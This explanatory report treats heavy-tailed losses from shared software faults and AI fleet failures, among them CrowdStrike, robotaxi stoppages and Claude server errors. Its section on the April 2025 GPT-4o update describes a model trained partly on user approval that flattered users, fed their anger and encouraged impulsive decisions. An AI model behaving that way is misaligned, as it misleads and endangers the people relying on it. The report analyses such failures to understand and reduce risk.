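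The main collections of AI incidents are the AI Incident Database, to which members of the public contribute, and a monitor that automatically groups news reports, run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged these two with a similar collection, AIAAIC, and counted 9,001 separate incidents since 2016. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) write in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor overrepresent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and underrepresent slow or diffuse harms, because both rely on the news.

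An entry in these databases can also represent almost any number of harmful events. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 12 entries for 2025, which they estimated to represent between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. A forecaster would have to decide what counts as one event before fitting a model.

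### Fitted tails for stolen records and fraud

In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2008) fitted a tail to the sizes of 956 incidents from 2000 to 2008 in which organizations lost control of personal records such as credit card numbers. They measured size by the number of records. The largest incident, at the retailer TJX, exposed more than 90 million.

The sizes of incidents above about 70,000 records followed a power law with an index of 0.7, plus or minus 0.1. If the 0.1 is one standard error, only about 50 of the 956 incidents were that large. Below that size, the list had fewer incidents than the power law predicts. Maillart and Sornette concluded that the list was missing small incidents, since criminals had infected tens of millions of home computers and almost none of the resulting thefts were on it.

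They also explained the index. The largest losses grew as organization size to the power 1.3. Organization sizes have an index of about 1, so the a/k formula used earlier for installed bases gives the losses an index of 1/1.3, or 0.77, which is within the error of the fit. The heavy tail apparently came from a few very large organizations with enormous databases. This partly supports the idea that losses from a shared fault depend on the number of copies in use, although most of these thefts involved a single organization.

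*Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette, 2019) cites a study in which the cost of a breach grew only as the number of lost records to the power 0.76, perhaps because thieves cannot exploit a huge haul before its owners react. Dividing the tail index for records, 0.7, by 0.76 gives an index of 0.92 for money, just below 1, the border between an infinite and a finite mean. But the cost study only covered breaches of up to 100,000 records, so it barely overlaps with the incidents in the fitted tail.

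Later estimates differ on how heavy the tail is. For the complaints to the French Gendarmerie, Dacorogna and colleagues' estimate of the tail index is about 1.24 in the terms used here, which implies the finite mean mentioned earlier. They report it as 0.81 because they define the index as the reciprocal of the one used here, so their figure is not directly comparable to 0.7.

Researchers also disagree about whether the tail is changing. One 2016 study of US data breaches found that the tail had become heavier, while another published that year found that it had not. The breach study by Wheatley and colleagues found that attacks by outsiders were becoming more frequent and larger. It predicted that hackers would take about 0.5 billion records in the US in the second half of 2018, with a 5 percent chance of more than 7 billion, which would have doubled the historical total. The actual figure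 was close to 0.5 billion. A heavy-tailed model predicts an ordinary half-year most of the time, so this result hardly tests the tail.

Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity*, applied several estimators to the 3,792 usable Advisen losses. Estimates of the index varied so much between methods that the same cyber risks could look either affordable to insure or uninsurable.

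None of these fits is for software accidents alone, and most of the losses came from crime. Fraud made up 87 percent of the French complaints. Criminals look for valuable targets, which could give their thefts a heavier tail than accidents have. But a faulty update can stop thousands of organizations at once, while a thief usually robs one at a time. A list of stolen records would not include the CrowdStrike outage. The index of 0.7 for lost identities is therefore weak evidence about the size of losses from faulty updates.

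### AI incidents: severity ratings and press coverage

The AI collections mostly contain ratings rather than measured losses. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) runs a tracker that adds ratings to entries from the AI Incident Database. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyzed 1,498 incidents from the tracker, each scored from 0 to 5 on ten kinds of harm. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents scored 1 and only ten scored 5.

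A forecaster cannot fit a power law to these scores. The scores rank incidents, but the step from 4 to 5 might represent $1 million or $1 billion, and the worst incidents all score 5. Many of the incidents are also not accidents. The tracker attributes 567 to malicious actors and 314 to the failures and limitations of AI systems.

In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) used similar ratings for 75 autonomous vehicle incidents between 2014 and 2025. They rated 33 as negligible, 39 as minor, three as substantial and none as severe, so 96 percent were negligible or minor.

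Abraham and colleagues warn against relying on these ratings, so they are weak evidence that such accidents have a thin tail. The scores come from a field that records impact on national security. Fatal crashes involving Tesla in 2016 and Uber in 2018 did not count as severe, while allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software counted as substantial. A death in one car may well have little effect on national security, so the scale is useless for measuring deaths.

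*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports a power law with an exponent of 2.53 for the number of news reports each AI incident received. A program sorted 264,776 reports into 54,386 incidents, the largest of which had 151 reports. The exponent does not supply the tail index of AI harm that the ratings lack, because the number of reports may not reflect how much harm an incident caused. For example, a chatbot that insulted a film star might get 100 reports, while a fatal dosing error in a small hospital might get one.

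The exponent also depends on how the program groups reports into incidents. Zhang and colleagues added a report to a group only if it matched every report already there. A looser rule merged more than 260,000 reports into one incident. In a test, the strict rule split 351 known incidents into 476 groups. The paper does not make clear whether 2.53 is a tail index in the sense used here or the exponent of the density curve, in which case the tail index would be 1.53.

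Older news coverage was just as loosely related to the amount of harm. The most reported story Ko and colleagues found was the aftermath of the year 2000 date problem, which drew 17,193 articles but had few notable consequences. Only one of the 100 most covered stories involved deaths.

### Which way the biases push

**Publicity** makes the tail look heavier if large accidents are more likely to enter the record than small ones. Suppose that the chance of being recorded grows as the size of the accident to the power g. The recorded accidents then have a tail index of

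$$a_{\text{recorded}} = a - g$$

If an accident ten times as large is twice as likely to make the news, g is about 0.3. A true index of 1.2 would then appear as 0.9, making a finite mean look infinite. A high threshold reduces this bias, because above some size every accident makes the news.

The number of incidents in press records can also rise or fall independently of the actual harm. California requires companies testing autonomous vehicles to report every collision. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AI Incident Database month by month and found a correlation of only 0.12. When the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its service in October 2023, its collisions fell almost to zero, but the number of incidents in the database rose because journalists were writing about Cruise.

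**Disputes over causation** can move the estimate in either direction because it depends heavily on a few large accidents. A forecaster who blamed the pilots for the 737 MAX crashes would drop them from the four-accident fit, which would raise the tail index from 0.52 to 0.85. The news stories contain similar cases. In one, the *Los Angeles Times* linked 102 deaths to sudden acceleration in Toyota cars, from a design flaw that required a software change "and other problems". The tail would look heavier if all 102 were counted as software deaths than if none were.

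Investigators also examine large accidents much more thoroughly than small ones. They may find the software fault behind a plane crash, while a hospital that sees a single unexplained burn may blame a heating pad. Small software accidents are then left out of the record, which again makes the tail look heavier.

**Secrecy** usually skews the records the same way, since a company can hide a small failure more easily than one that grounds flights. Malavasi and colleagues expect that many cyber events never reach the Advisen database because companies fear for their reputations. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 AI incidents with the securities filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2 percent of them. The companies disclosed possible dangers much more often, and their filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67 percent of system failures.

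Secrecy would have the opposite effect if it hid a very large loss. Armed forces and private companies could more plausibly hide such a loss than listed companies, whose investors would notice billions of dollars missing. Omitting even one such loss could raise the estimated index a good deal, as the 737 MAX example shows.

Errors in **modelled losses** affect the index less than one might expect. Doubling every loss, along with the threshold, leaves the index unchanged. Doubling a single loss has little effect because the formula uses logarithms. If the CrowdStrike outage cost $10 billion instead of $5.4 billion, the index for the four accidents would fall from 0.52 to 0.48.

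Larger exaggerations matter more, and they tend to occur in the largest reported losses. Peters and colleagues question whether many of the extreme amounts in the Advisen data ever became real losses. Among 668 losses in the information sector, the median was under $38,000 and the largest was $5 billion, about 62 percent of the sector's total. If victims or their lawyers inflated such figures, the tail of the loss distribution looks heavier than it is.

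Some models instead underestimate extreme losses. A common shortcut is to multiply the number of affected users by a standard cost per user, which gives the losses the same tail shape as the user numbers. That tail is too light if a few users lose far more than the standard amount.

Losses cannot exceed what is exposed, and exposure grows with the installed base, so a loss distribution fitted to old accidents understates the chance of very large losses in the future. In their breach study, Wheatley and colleagues point out that the largest possible theft depends on the largest existing database, so the power law stops there until someone builds a bigger one. In Maillart and Sornette's data, doubling an organization's size multiplied its largest losses by about 2.5.

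Driverless cars have grown much faster than that. Abraham and colleagues report that deployment grew roughly a hundredfold over the period they studied, so the early years could not have produced a failure of 100,000 cars. A forecaster can partly correct for this growth by fitting the share of each fleet that failed and applying it to today's fleet. This requires knowing the fleet's size at the time of each accident, which most of the records do not give.

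### What an absence of events proves

No software accident is known to have killed 10,000 people. If computers have controlled dangerous things for about 50 years, it is tempting to conclude that such an accident is nearly impossible. Suppose, however, that it has the same chance p of happening each year. The chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest value of p that the record still allows with 95 percent confidence:

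$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works well when n is more than about 20.

| Years without an event | Highest yearly chance still allowed |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Fifty years without such an accident are therefore consistent with a yearly chance of up to about 6 percent, or roughly one accident every 17 years. A forecaster who initially considered every yearly chance equally likely would now estimate the chance for next year at 1 in 52, or about 2 percent. A much lower estimate would require good engineering reasons to think such accidents are rare, because the record alone cannot justify it.

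CrowdStrike's decade without a major outage was consistent with a yearly chance of one as high as 26 percent. Counting its roughly 40,000 file releases instead of years makes the record sound more impressive but doesn't lower that limit. The chance per release could still be as high as about 1 in 13,000, which at about 4,000 releases a year is again 26 percent a year.

The same formula applies to incidents. Even if the severity ratings for autonomous vehicles had measured physical harm properly, finding no severe incidents among 75 would not rule out a severe-incident rate of about 4 percent.

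The record for AI is shorter, and exposure is changing. About four years have passed since the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 without an AI catastrophe, which by itself is consistent with a yearly chance of up to 53 percent. That limit assumes every year is equally risky. If risk is proportional to use, and use doubles every year, the fifth year will contain slightly more use than the first four combined, and the limit for that year is 96 percent. A longer record would not lower this limit much while use kept doubling, because each new year would still contain about as much use as all the years before it.

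## Staged rollouts, limits on spread, and recovery

Large cloud operators defend against shared faults in three main ways. They release each change to a few machines first, divide services into parts that can fail separately, and prepare to undo a bad change quickly and work by hand in the meantime. These defenses limit a fault's blast radius (the largest set of units or users it can affect) and how long the damage lasts.

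### Releasing a change in stages

Most incidents at Google start with new code or new settings, according to *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of the company's engineering guidance. The Amazon engineer Brooker (2022) explains in *Software Deployment, Speed, and Safety* that spare machines give little protection against a bad change, because a single release can reach all of them.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, releases changes slowly. AWS (2021) told the US standards agency that each change starts on "one box", which handles at most 10 percent of the requests in its area. The change then spreads to the rest of a region with little traffic, a busy region, and larger groups of regions. The system waits at least an hour after each one-box stage and 12 hours after the first region, so a typical change takes four or five business days to go worldwide. If errors or delays rise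 too far, the system automatically restores the previous version, often before an engineer has responded.

Engineers call the first group a canary, after the birds that warned miners of gas. In Google's example, the new version receives 5 percent of traffic, and a defect makes 20 percent of those requests fail. That is 1 percent of all requests, so the defect is easy to miss in the overall error rate. Engineers therefore compare the canary's error rate with that of the machines still running the old version.

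Suppose a company sends a change to 1 percent of its machines, then to 10 percent, then to all of them, and each of the first two stages catches a bad change with probability 0.8.

| Outcome | Share of bad changes | Machines exposed | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught at the 1% stage | 80% | 1% | 0.8% |
| Caught at the 10% stage | 16% | 10% | 1.6% |
| Not caught | 4% | 100% | 4.0% |

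With staging, a bad change reaches 6.4 percent of machines on average. Nearly two-thirds of that average comes from the 4 percent of bad changes that still reach every machine. Staging makes these fleet-wide failures 25 times rarer, but they affect just as many machines when they happen.

Staging also changes the shape of the severity tail, which could mislead forecasters. In the example, every bad change reaches at least 1 percent of machines, one in five reaches at least 10 percent, and one in 25 reaches them all. A fivefold drop for each tenfold increase in size matches a power law with a tail index of about 0.7, although the example has only three sizes and a firm upper limit. Without staging, every bad change would reach every machine, so the outcome would be far worse but the sizes would not vary. A low tail index can therefore arise partly because companies catch most of their faults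 early.

The 4 percent figure depends on the assumption that the second stage catches 80 percent of the faults the first stage missed. This is optimistic, because faults that the first stage misses tend to be hard to notice. If the first stage caught 80 percent of bad changes and neither stage could detect the rest, 20 percent would reach everyone and the average exposure would be 20.8 percent.

Real catch rates may also be lower than 0.8. Google Cloud's *Canary analysis* reports that Waze, the navigation-app company, thinks canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents. If changes cause most incidents at Waze, as they do at Google, canaries prevent fewer than half of the incidents that changes cause, whereas the two stages in the example stop 96 percent of bad changes before they reach everyone. The comparison is loose because a canary can also shrink an incident without preventing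 it.

### Faults that a trial misses

A trial can only catch a fault that causes a failure during the trial. Suppose a fault strikes one machine in 10,000 per day, and a company tries the new version on 1,000 machines for one day. The chance of seeing even one failure is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{1000} \approx 9.5\%$$

To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure, the company would have to run the trial for a month or use 30,000 machines for a day. In a fleet of 8.5 million machines, the same fault would cause about 850 failures a day. Even in a larger trial, engineers might dismiss one or two crashes as bad luck.

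Staged rollouts are nearly useless against faults as rare as the one in the Boeing 737 MAX. At one crash per 220 aircraft-years, a month-long trial with four aircraft would have had about a 1 in 660 chance of including a crash. Engineers have to find such faults by analysis and testing instead.

The conditions of the trial matter as well as its size. Google warns that performance defects usually appear only under heavy load, so a release at a quiet hour may miss them. AWS sends changes to a busy region second because customers there are likely to use all of the new code. It also waits for both a minimum time and a minimum number of requests, since few problems will show up in a service that nobody is using.

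A staged rollout can miss a fault when the input that triggers it does not exist yet. CrowdStrike used a staged rollout for the faulty code behind its 2024 outage, but no detection rule triggered the fault until months later.

### What CrowdStrike changed

Before the outage, CrowdStrike released its code in stages, but not its detection rules. Delta Air Lines has argued in court that testing the July rule on a single computer would have exposed the error.

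By August 6, 2024, CrowdStrike had begun sending new rules to a canary group and then to successively larger groups, according to its *Executive Summary* (2024). It waits between groups to collect data and withdraws a rule that causes problems. Customers can now also choose when and where to install new rules.

CrowdStrike also made narrower repairs. It corrected the miscount in the template and added a check that keeps the sensor from reading past the end of its list. It planned further checks in the program that approves new rules and hired two outside firms to review its code. The company describes the July failure as "now incapable of recurring", which is plausible for that exact error. The staged release matters more for the future because it also gives some protection against errors nobody has thought of.

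### Dividing a service into cells

A company can also run many small copies of a service, called cells, and assign each customer to one of them. AWS's *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2024) compares cells to a ship's watertight compartments. If one of ten equal cells fails, 90 percent of requests continue as normal. Cells limit the damage from overload, corrupted data and "poison pill" requests, which crash whatever server receives them.

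Dividing a service into cells affects the most severe failures differently than staged rollouts do. A service with ten cells may fail ten times as often, with each failure a tenth as large, so the typical failure would be smaller but the average harm over time would stay the same. AWS expects that average to fall too, because engineers can test a small cell to its limits and repair it faster.

The benefit is larger if harm grows faster than the number of users affected. Harm would have to grow as that number to the power 1.8 to give software losses the same tail index as nuclear accidents, by the estimate used earlier. Ten failures of a tenth the size would then do only 16 percent as much harm as one full-size failure:

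$$10 \times (0.1)^{1.8} \approx 0.16$$

But the cells all run the same software. If a date triggers a fault, or the company sends a bad setting to every cell at once, they can all fail together, much as Google Cloud's regions did in June 2025. Cells therefore limit the damage from a bad release only if the company updates them a few at a time. The cells also share the program that directs customers to them, so AWS advises keeping that program as simple as possible.

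Companies can use shuffle-sharding to limit the damage one customer does within a cell. Suppose eight servers are divided into four fixed pairs, and each customer uses one pair. If one customer's requests crash both of its servers, a quarter of the other customers lose both of theirs. If the company instead assigns each customer two servers at random, there are 28 possible pairs, and only about one in 28 of the other customers loses both. Customers who lose one server can keep using the other, if it can handle the extra load.

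More cells mean more copies of the service to operate, and AWS warns that this raises costs and complexity. Smaller cells limit damage better, but a large customer may not fit into one.

### Rollback and repair by hand

Rollback means replacing a bad version with an earlier one that worked. It depends on the affected machines still being able to receive instructions, and the computers crashed by CrowdStrike's file often could not. TechTarget reported that someone had to restart each machine in safe mode, a minimal version of Windows, and delete the file. If that took 15 minutes per machine, fixing 8.5 million machines would take about 2.1 million hours of work.

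Microsoft and CrowdStrike released tools to speed up the repairs. By the evening of July 24, the number of Windows sensors online was more than 97 percent of the previous week's level, according to a CrowdStrike statement quoted by SC Media (2024). The figure reached about 99 percent on July 29. That was close to a full recovery, since the number of connected sensors normally varies by about 1 percent from week to week.

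These percentages cover all of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors, including any on computers that never crashed, so the share of crashed computers back in use may have been lower. They also don't measure whether the organizations that owned the computers were working normally again.

Microsoft has since tried to make this kind of repair less dependent on technicians. In November 2024 it announced Quick Machine Recovery, which it added to Windows the following year. When a computer repeatedly fails to start, this feature can open a separate recovery system, connect to the internet and download a fix from Microsoft. It could save much of the manual work in another outage like CrowdStrike's, but only if the computer has a working network connection and Microsoft has already prepared a fix. Microsoft has also been developing ways for security products to run outside the Windows kernel.

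### Why Delta took longer to recover

American Airlines had largely recovered by the evening of July 19, United took about three days, and Delta did not return to normal until July 25. Delta canceled about 7,000 flights, affecting some 1.3 million passengers, so the 3,000 cancellations reported earlier for all airlines must be an early count.

Delta said it had to reset about 40,000 servers by hand. It also said that 60 percent of its most important systems, including backups, ran on Windows, so those backups offered little protection against a fault that crashed Windows. But slow computer repairs explain only part of the delay. Delta's crew-tracking program was running again by about 11 a.m. on the first day, but by then it had more schedule changes than it could process, and Delta could not match pilots and flight attendants to flights. Crew members who reached the gate sometimes hit their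 legal limit on working hours before the rest of the crew arrived. Delta then canceled the flight, which left more people and aircraft in the wrong places for the next day.

A simple model shows how a short outage can cause a long disruption. Suppose λ changes normally arrive each hour, the computer is down for T hours, and staff handle a share m of the work by hand. Afterwards, the computer can process μ changes an hour while λ′ new ones arrive. The time needed to clear the backlog is

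$$\frac{(1-m)\,\lambda\,T}{\mu - \lambda'}$$

If a system receives 800 jobs an hour and can process 1,000, the backlog from a ten-hour outage takes another 40 hours to clear when no work is done by hand. If staff can do half the work by hand during the outage, it takes 20. If the disruption raises arrivals to 950 an hour during recovery, clearing the full backlog of 8,000 jobs takes 160 hours, or nearly a week, and at 1,000 arrivals an hour it never clears.

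These numbers are invented, but Delta's troubles fit the pattern. An airline with more spare capacity, or with staff who could assign crews by hand, would probably have recovered sooner from the same crash. Delta blamed CrowdStrike's update and its own heavy reliance on CrowdStrike and Microsoft, while those companies blamed Delta's outdated systems and said it had turned down offers of help. Both explanations could be partly right, since the update started the disruption but other airlines recovered much faster.

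### The PHP patches of October 2026

A slow release is dangerous when the change is an urgent repair. In October 2026, maintainers of the programming language PHP had to fix two critical flaws known as PHP2Shell, which could let an attacker run programs on a web server without logging in. PHP runs about 70 percent of websites. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security* that the flaws had existed for more than a decade. Researchers found related bugs in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they seemed impossible to exploit. Another team later used AI to build working attacks.

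The maintainers scheduled the fixes for October 21, but an attacker had already tried to exploit the flaws on October 17. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass activity began shortly after the fixes came out. Attackers can find a flaw by comparing the old code with the published fix, so the maintainers had no good way to release the fixes publicly in stages.

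Website owners could still install the fixes in stages on their own servers. Suppose a fix has probability b of causing an outage that costs C₁ per machine, and that an unpatched machine has a daily chance h of a break-in that costs C₂. With the three stages from the earlier example, a bad fix would reach 6.4 percent of machines on average, so staging would avoid 93.6 percent of the expected outage cost. If staging delays the fix by D days for a typical machine, it is worthwhile when

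$$0.936\,b\,C_1 > h\,D\,C_2$$

If b and h are both 1 percent and the delay is four days, staging makes sense only if an outage costs more than about 4.3 times as much as a break-in. A break-in can expose customers' data permanently, so in this case most owners should install the fix quickly.

A trial of one hour is much easier to justify. If the owner tries the fix on 1 percent of machines for an hour and this catches only half of bad fixes, the trial is still worthwhile when an outage does more than about a twelfth as much harm as a break-in. An hour would have been plenty to catch an error like CrowdStrike's. AWS similarly puts urgent security fixes through all the usual stages with shorter waits, after a review by some of its most experienced engineers.

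The PHP fixes spread unevenly. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and whether they already had it. Many servers were running outdated versions. This gradual spread had little of the benefit of a planned trial, because the first people to install a fix may have no way to warn everyone else.

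Some owners took their sites offline until they could install the fix, accepting a short outage to avoid a possible break-in. Others looked for temporary settings that might block an attack. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a reply from the PHP developer Gina Peter Banyard that "the only mitigation is patching".

The expected mass break-ins largely did not happen, and Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted. The absence of a disaster can't settle this, because either fast patching or an exaggerated threat could explain it. The rush may also have done harm, since officials blamed hurried patching for some of the November 2026 outages. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*, reports that another serious flaw in PHP did not get an emergency fix.

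### Rolling back an AI model

An AI model's weights are a set of files, so a provider that runs the model on its own servers can easily keep the old files and switch back to them, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in 2025. Rolling back fixes a fault only if the old model does not share it. Two versions trained on much of the same data may have the same fault, just as Knight Capital's older software contained the code that was causing its losses. Customers may also have adapted their products to the new model, and some of those products could stop working properly with the old one.

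Trials of AI models can cover far more cases than the 1,000-machine trial described earlier. If a service handles a billion requests a day, a 1 percent trial covers ten million, and a fault that affects one request in a million will appear about ten times on the first day. But Google's guidance relies heavily on error codes and response times to detect faults, and a server that returns a dangerously wrong answer may still record the request as successful. The provider also has to judge the answers themselves, and the chance of catching a bad model depends on how good those judgments are.

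Rollback also cannot undo what a model has already done. Writing about databases, Brooker points out that restoring the old program does not repair the damage once a program has corrupted, lost or leaked data. If an AI agent has sent payments, deleted files or published private records, switching back to the earlier model does not reverse those actions. Notes that the agent saved for later use may also mislead the model that replaces it.

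Suppose a model writes a million programs a day, and a fault puts a dangerous security flaw in one of every 10,000. If the provider restores the old model after 30 days, 3,000 flawed programs will remain in other people's products. The provider may not know where those programs are, and they may work normally until an attacker finds the flaws.

Companies can make more of an agent's actions reversible, for example by keeping backups that it cannot alter or by holding large payments for a few hours before sending them. This gives people more time to notice a fault while they can still undo its effects.

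## AI systems that have failed as a fleet

A few AI fleets have already failed because of a single fault or change. Robotaxis stopped in traffic in two cities, a change in training made ChatGPT flatter its users, and server errors made Anthropic's Claude models give worse answers for weeks. Some of these faults were in the AI model itself, but most were in the ordinary software and procedures around it.

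### Robotaxis in Wuhan

Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, had more than 1,000 driverless cars in Wuhan, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026). On the evening of March 31, 2026, at least 100 of them stopped where they were, some in the middle lanes of ring roads. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that police began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m.

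The robotaxis' doors still opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into traffic. A few stayed inside for nearly two hours, according to local media cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Police reported no injuries, but CarExpert mentions at least three road accidents linked to the stoppage.

Police suspected a system failure. *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (The Star, 2026) reports that neither Baidu nor the government had published the cause by late July. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought the cars had probably lost contact with Baidu's servers and that the driving software had not failed. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) also describes a passenger whose car played a recorded message about a "network issue" after half an hour.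 *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a commentary on a Chinese news site, states as fact that the lost connection triggered a safety routine that stops the car on the spot.

If that is right, the cars behaved as designed. But it does not explain why only about a tenth of the fleet is known to have stopped. The others may have been parked or connected in some other way, or they may have stopped without anyone counting them.

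Baidu suspended the Wuhan service on April 1 and reopened it in three districts about four months later, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). The Chinese government also stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars nationwide, which prevented companies from adding cars, starting test projects or entering new cities, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Permits resumed only after an industry-wide review ended in late June, so the halt also held back Baidu's competitors, whose cars were not involved in the failure.

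### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic signals. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 1,000 cars in the city. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog. Cars stopped in intersections and traffic lanes while they waited for answers.

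The Voice of San Francisco reports almost 1,600 stoppages in total, or about one for every four or five dark signals the cars crossed. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, gives a similar figure, but for the number of robotaxis rather than stoppages. The fleet was smaller than that, so some cars must have stopped more than once.

People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, according to SFCTA. Stopped cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters heading to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency staff once spent 53 minutes on hold before reaching anyone at Waymo.

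Waymo ended the disruption by suspending service that evening, directing the cars to pull over and returning them to depots in groups. It then began sending the whole fleet an update with information about power cuts, so that cars could cross dark intersections more decisively. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

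Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars quoted by Fortune (2025), saw no software failure in the cars and called it an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. That fairly describes the staffing, but if software includes its requirements, the confirmation rule was also a fault, and changing it would probably have prevented most of the stoppages. By the repair test, this was a common-mode failure that the power cut triggered. It then got worse through a cascade, as each waiting car lengthened the queue for the others. Stanford CIS, a research center at Stanford's law school, notes that some robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis.

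### Why stopping is safe for one car and hazardous for a hundred

A robotaxi usually stops when its software can't determine what to do, because stopping is less likely to kill someone than driving on. Other drivers go around it, and a remote worker gets it moving again within minutes. This works only if few cars need help at the same time.

Suppose a company has 1,000 cars and ten remote workers, who each take five minutes to answer a request. Together the workers can answer 120 requests an hour. On a normal day, a moving car asks for help once every 20 hours. The workers then get about 50 requests an hour, and about four cars are stopped at any moment.

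Now suppose a power cut makes each moving car ask once every two hours. Requests outrun the workers, and cars pile up in the queue. Stopped cars make no new requests, so the number of moving cars, M, falls until requests match what the workers can answer:

$$0.5\,M = 120 \quad\Rightarrow\quad M = 240$$

The other 760 cars are stopped in the road. A tenfold rise in requests per car increased the number of stopped cars about 180-fold. To keep nearly all the cars moving, the company would need more than four times as many workers, and they would have almost nothing to do on an ordinary day. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote operations for such emergencies, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

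Stopped cars also do more harm when there are others nearby. On a road with two lanes in each direction, one stopped car leaves a lane open, but two can close that side of the road. Suppose n cars stop at random among 10,000 short stretches of road, and that two cars in the same stretch are enough to close it. The expected number of pairs that share a stretch is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2 \times 10{,}000}$$

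That is about 0.5 closed stretches for 100 cars and 50 for 1,000. This part of the harm therefore grows roughly as the square of the fleet size, slightly faster than the power of 1.8 needed to match the nuclear tail. The rest of the harm grows more slowly, because one car can block a narrow street by itself and traffic that has already stopped cannot get much worse.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points out that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block emergency crews in an earthquake, flood or fire. Any of these could knock out traffic signals and phone networks, so the cars may be most likely to stop together when the most people need an ambulance.

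A car that could pull off the road without help would avoid much of this. China has issued a mandatory safety standard for automated driving that takes effect on July 1, 2027, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory safety standard*. The final draft required cars to cope on their own when the connection is bad or remote help fails, 凤凰网科技 reports.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and it began to flatter users, endorse their doubts, feed their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account.

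OpenAI trains a model partly by scoring its answers and making high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. The scores combine several signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it is safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

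The update passed OpenAI's automated tests, none of which checked specifically for flattery. The company also tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the other results were good, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

A larger trial would not have helped, and might have made OpenAI more confident in its mistake, because the company had trained the model partly on users' approval and then relied heavily on that approval to judge the result. CrowdStrike's checking program had a similar weakness.

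OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so the episode lasted about five days.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. That is an upper limit on the number affected, since many of them would not have used the new version in those few days or asked it anything where flattery mattered. OpenAI acknowledged that such behavior could raise concerns about mental health, emotional reliance and risky conduct, but neither of its accounts gives an estimate of how many people the update harmed.

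### Claude's server errors

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three separate errors that made Anthropic's Claude models give worse answers in August and September 2025.

- A routing error mishandled some requests to the model Sonnet 4. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16 percent of them.
- A wrong setting on some servers corrupted the text that several models were producing.
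- A latent fault in a compiler, a program that translates code for a particular chip, affected the model Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

The models' weights were not at fault, but customers saw much the same results as they would have with worse weights. The routing error lasted from August 5 to September 4, according to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), and the company opened its public incident report only in early September. Engineers ended the problem by correcting each error.

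Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2025). The company's privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, which kept the compiler fault from reaching every copy. But the variety of chips also meant that customers reported different symptoms at different rates, so the complaints did not point to one cause and the problem probably lasted longer.

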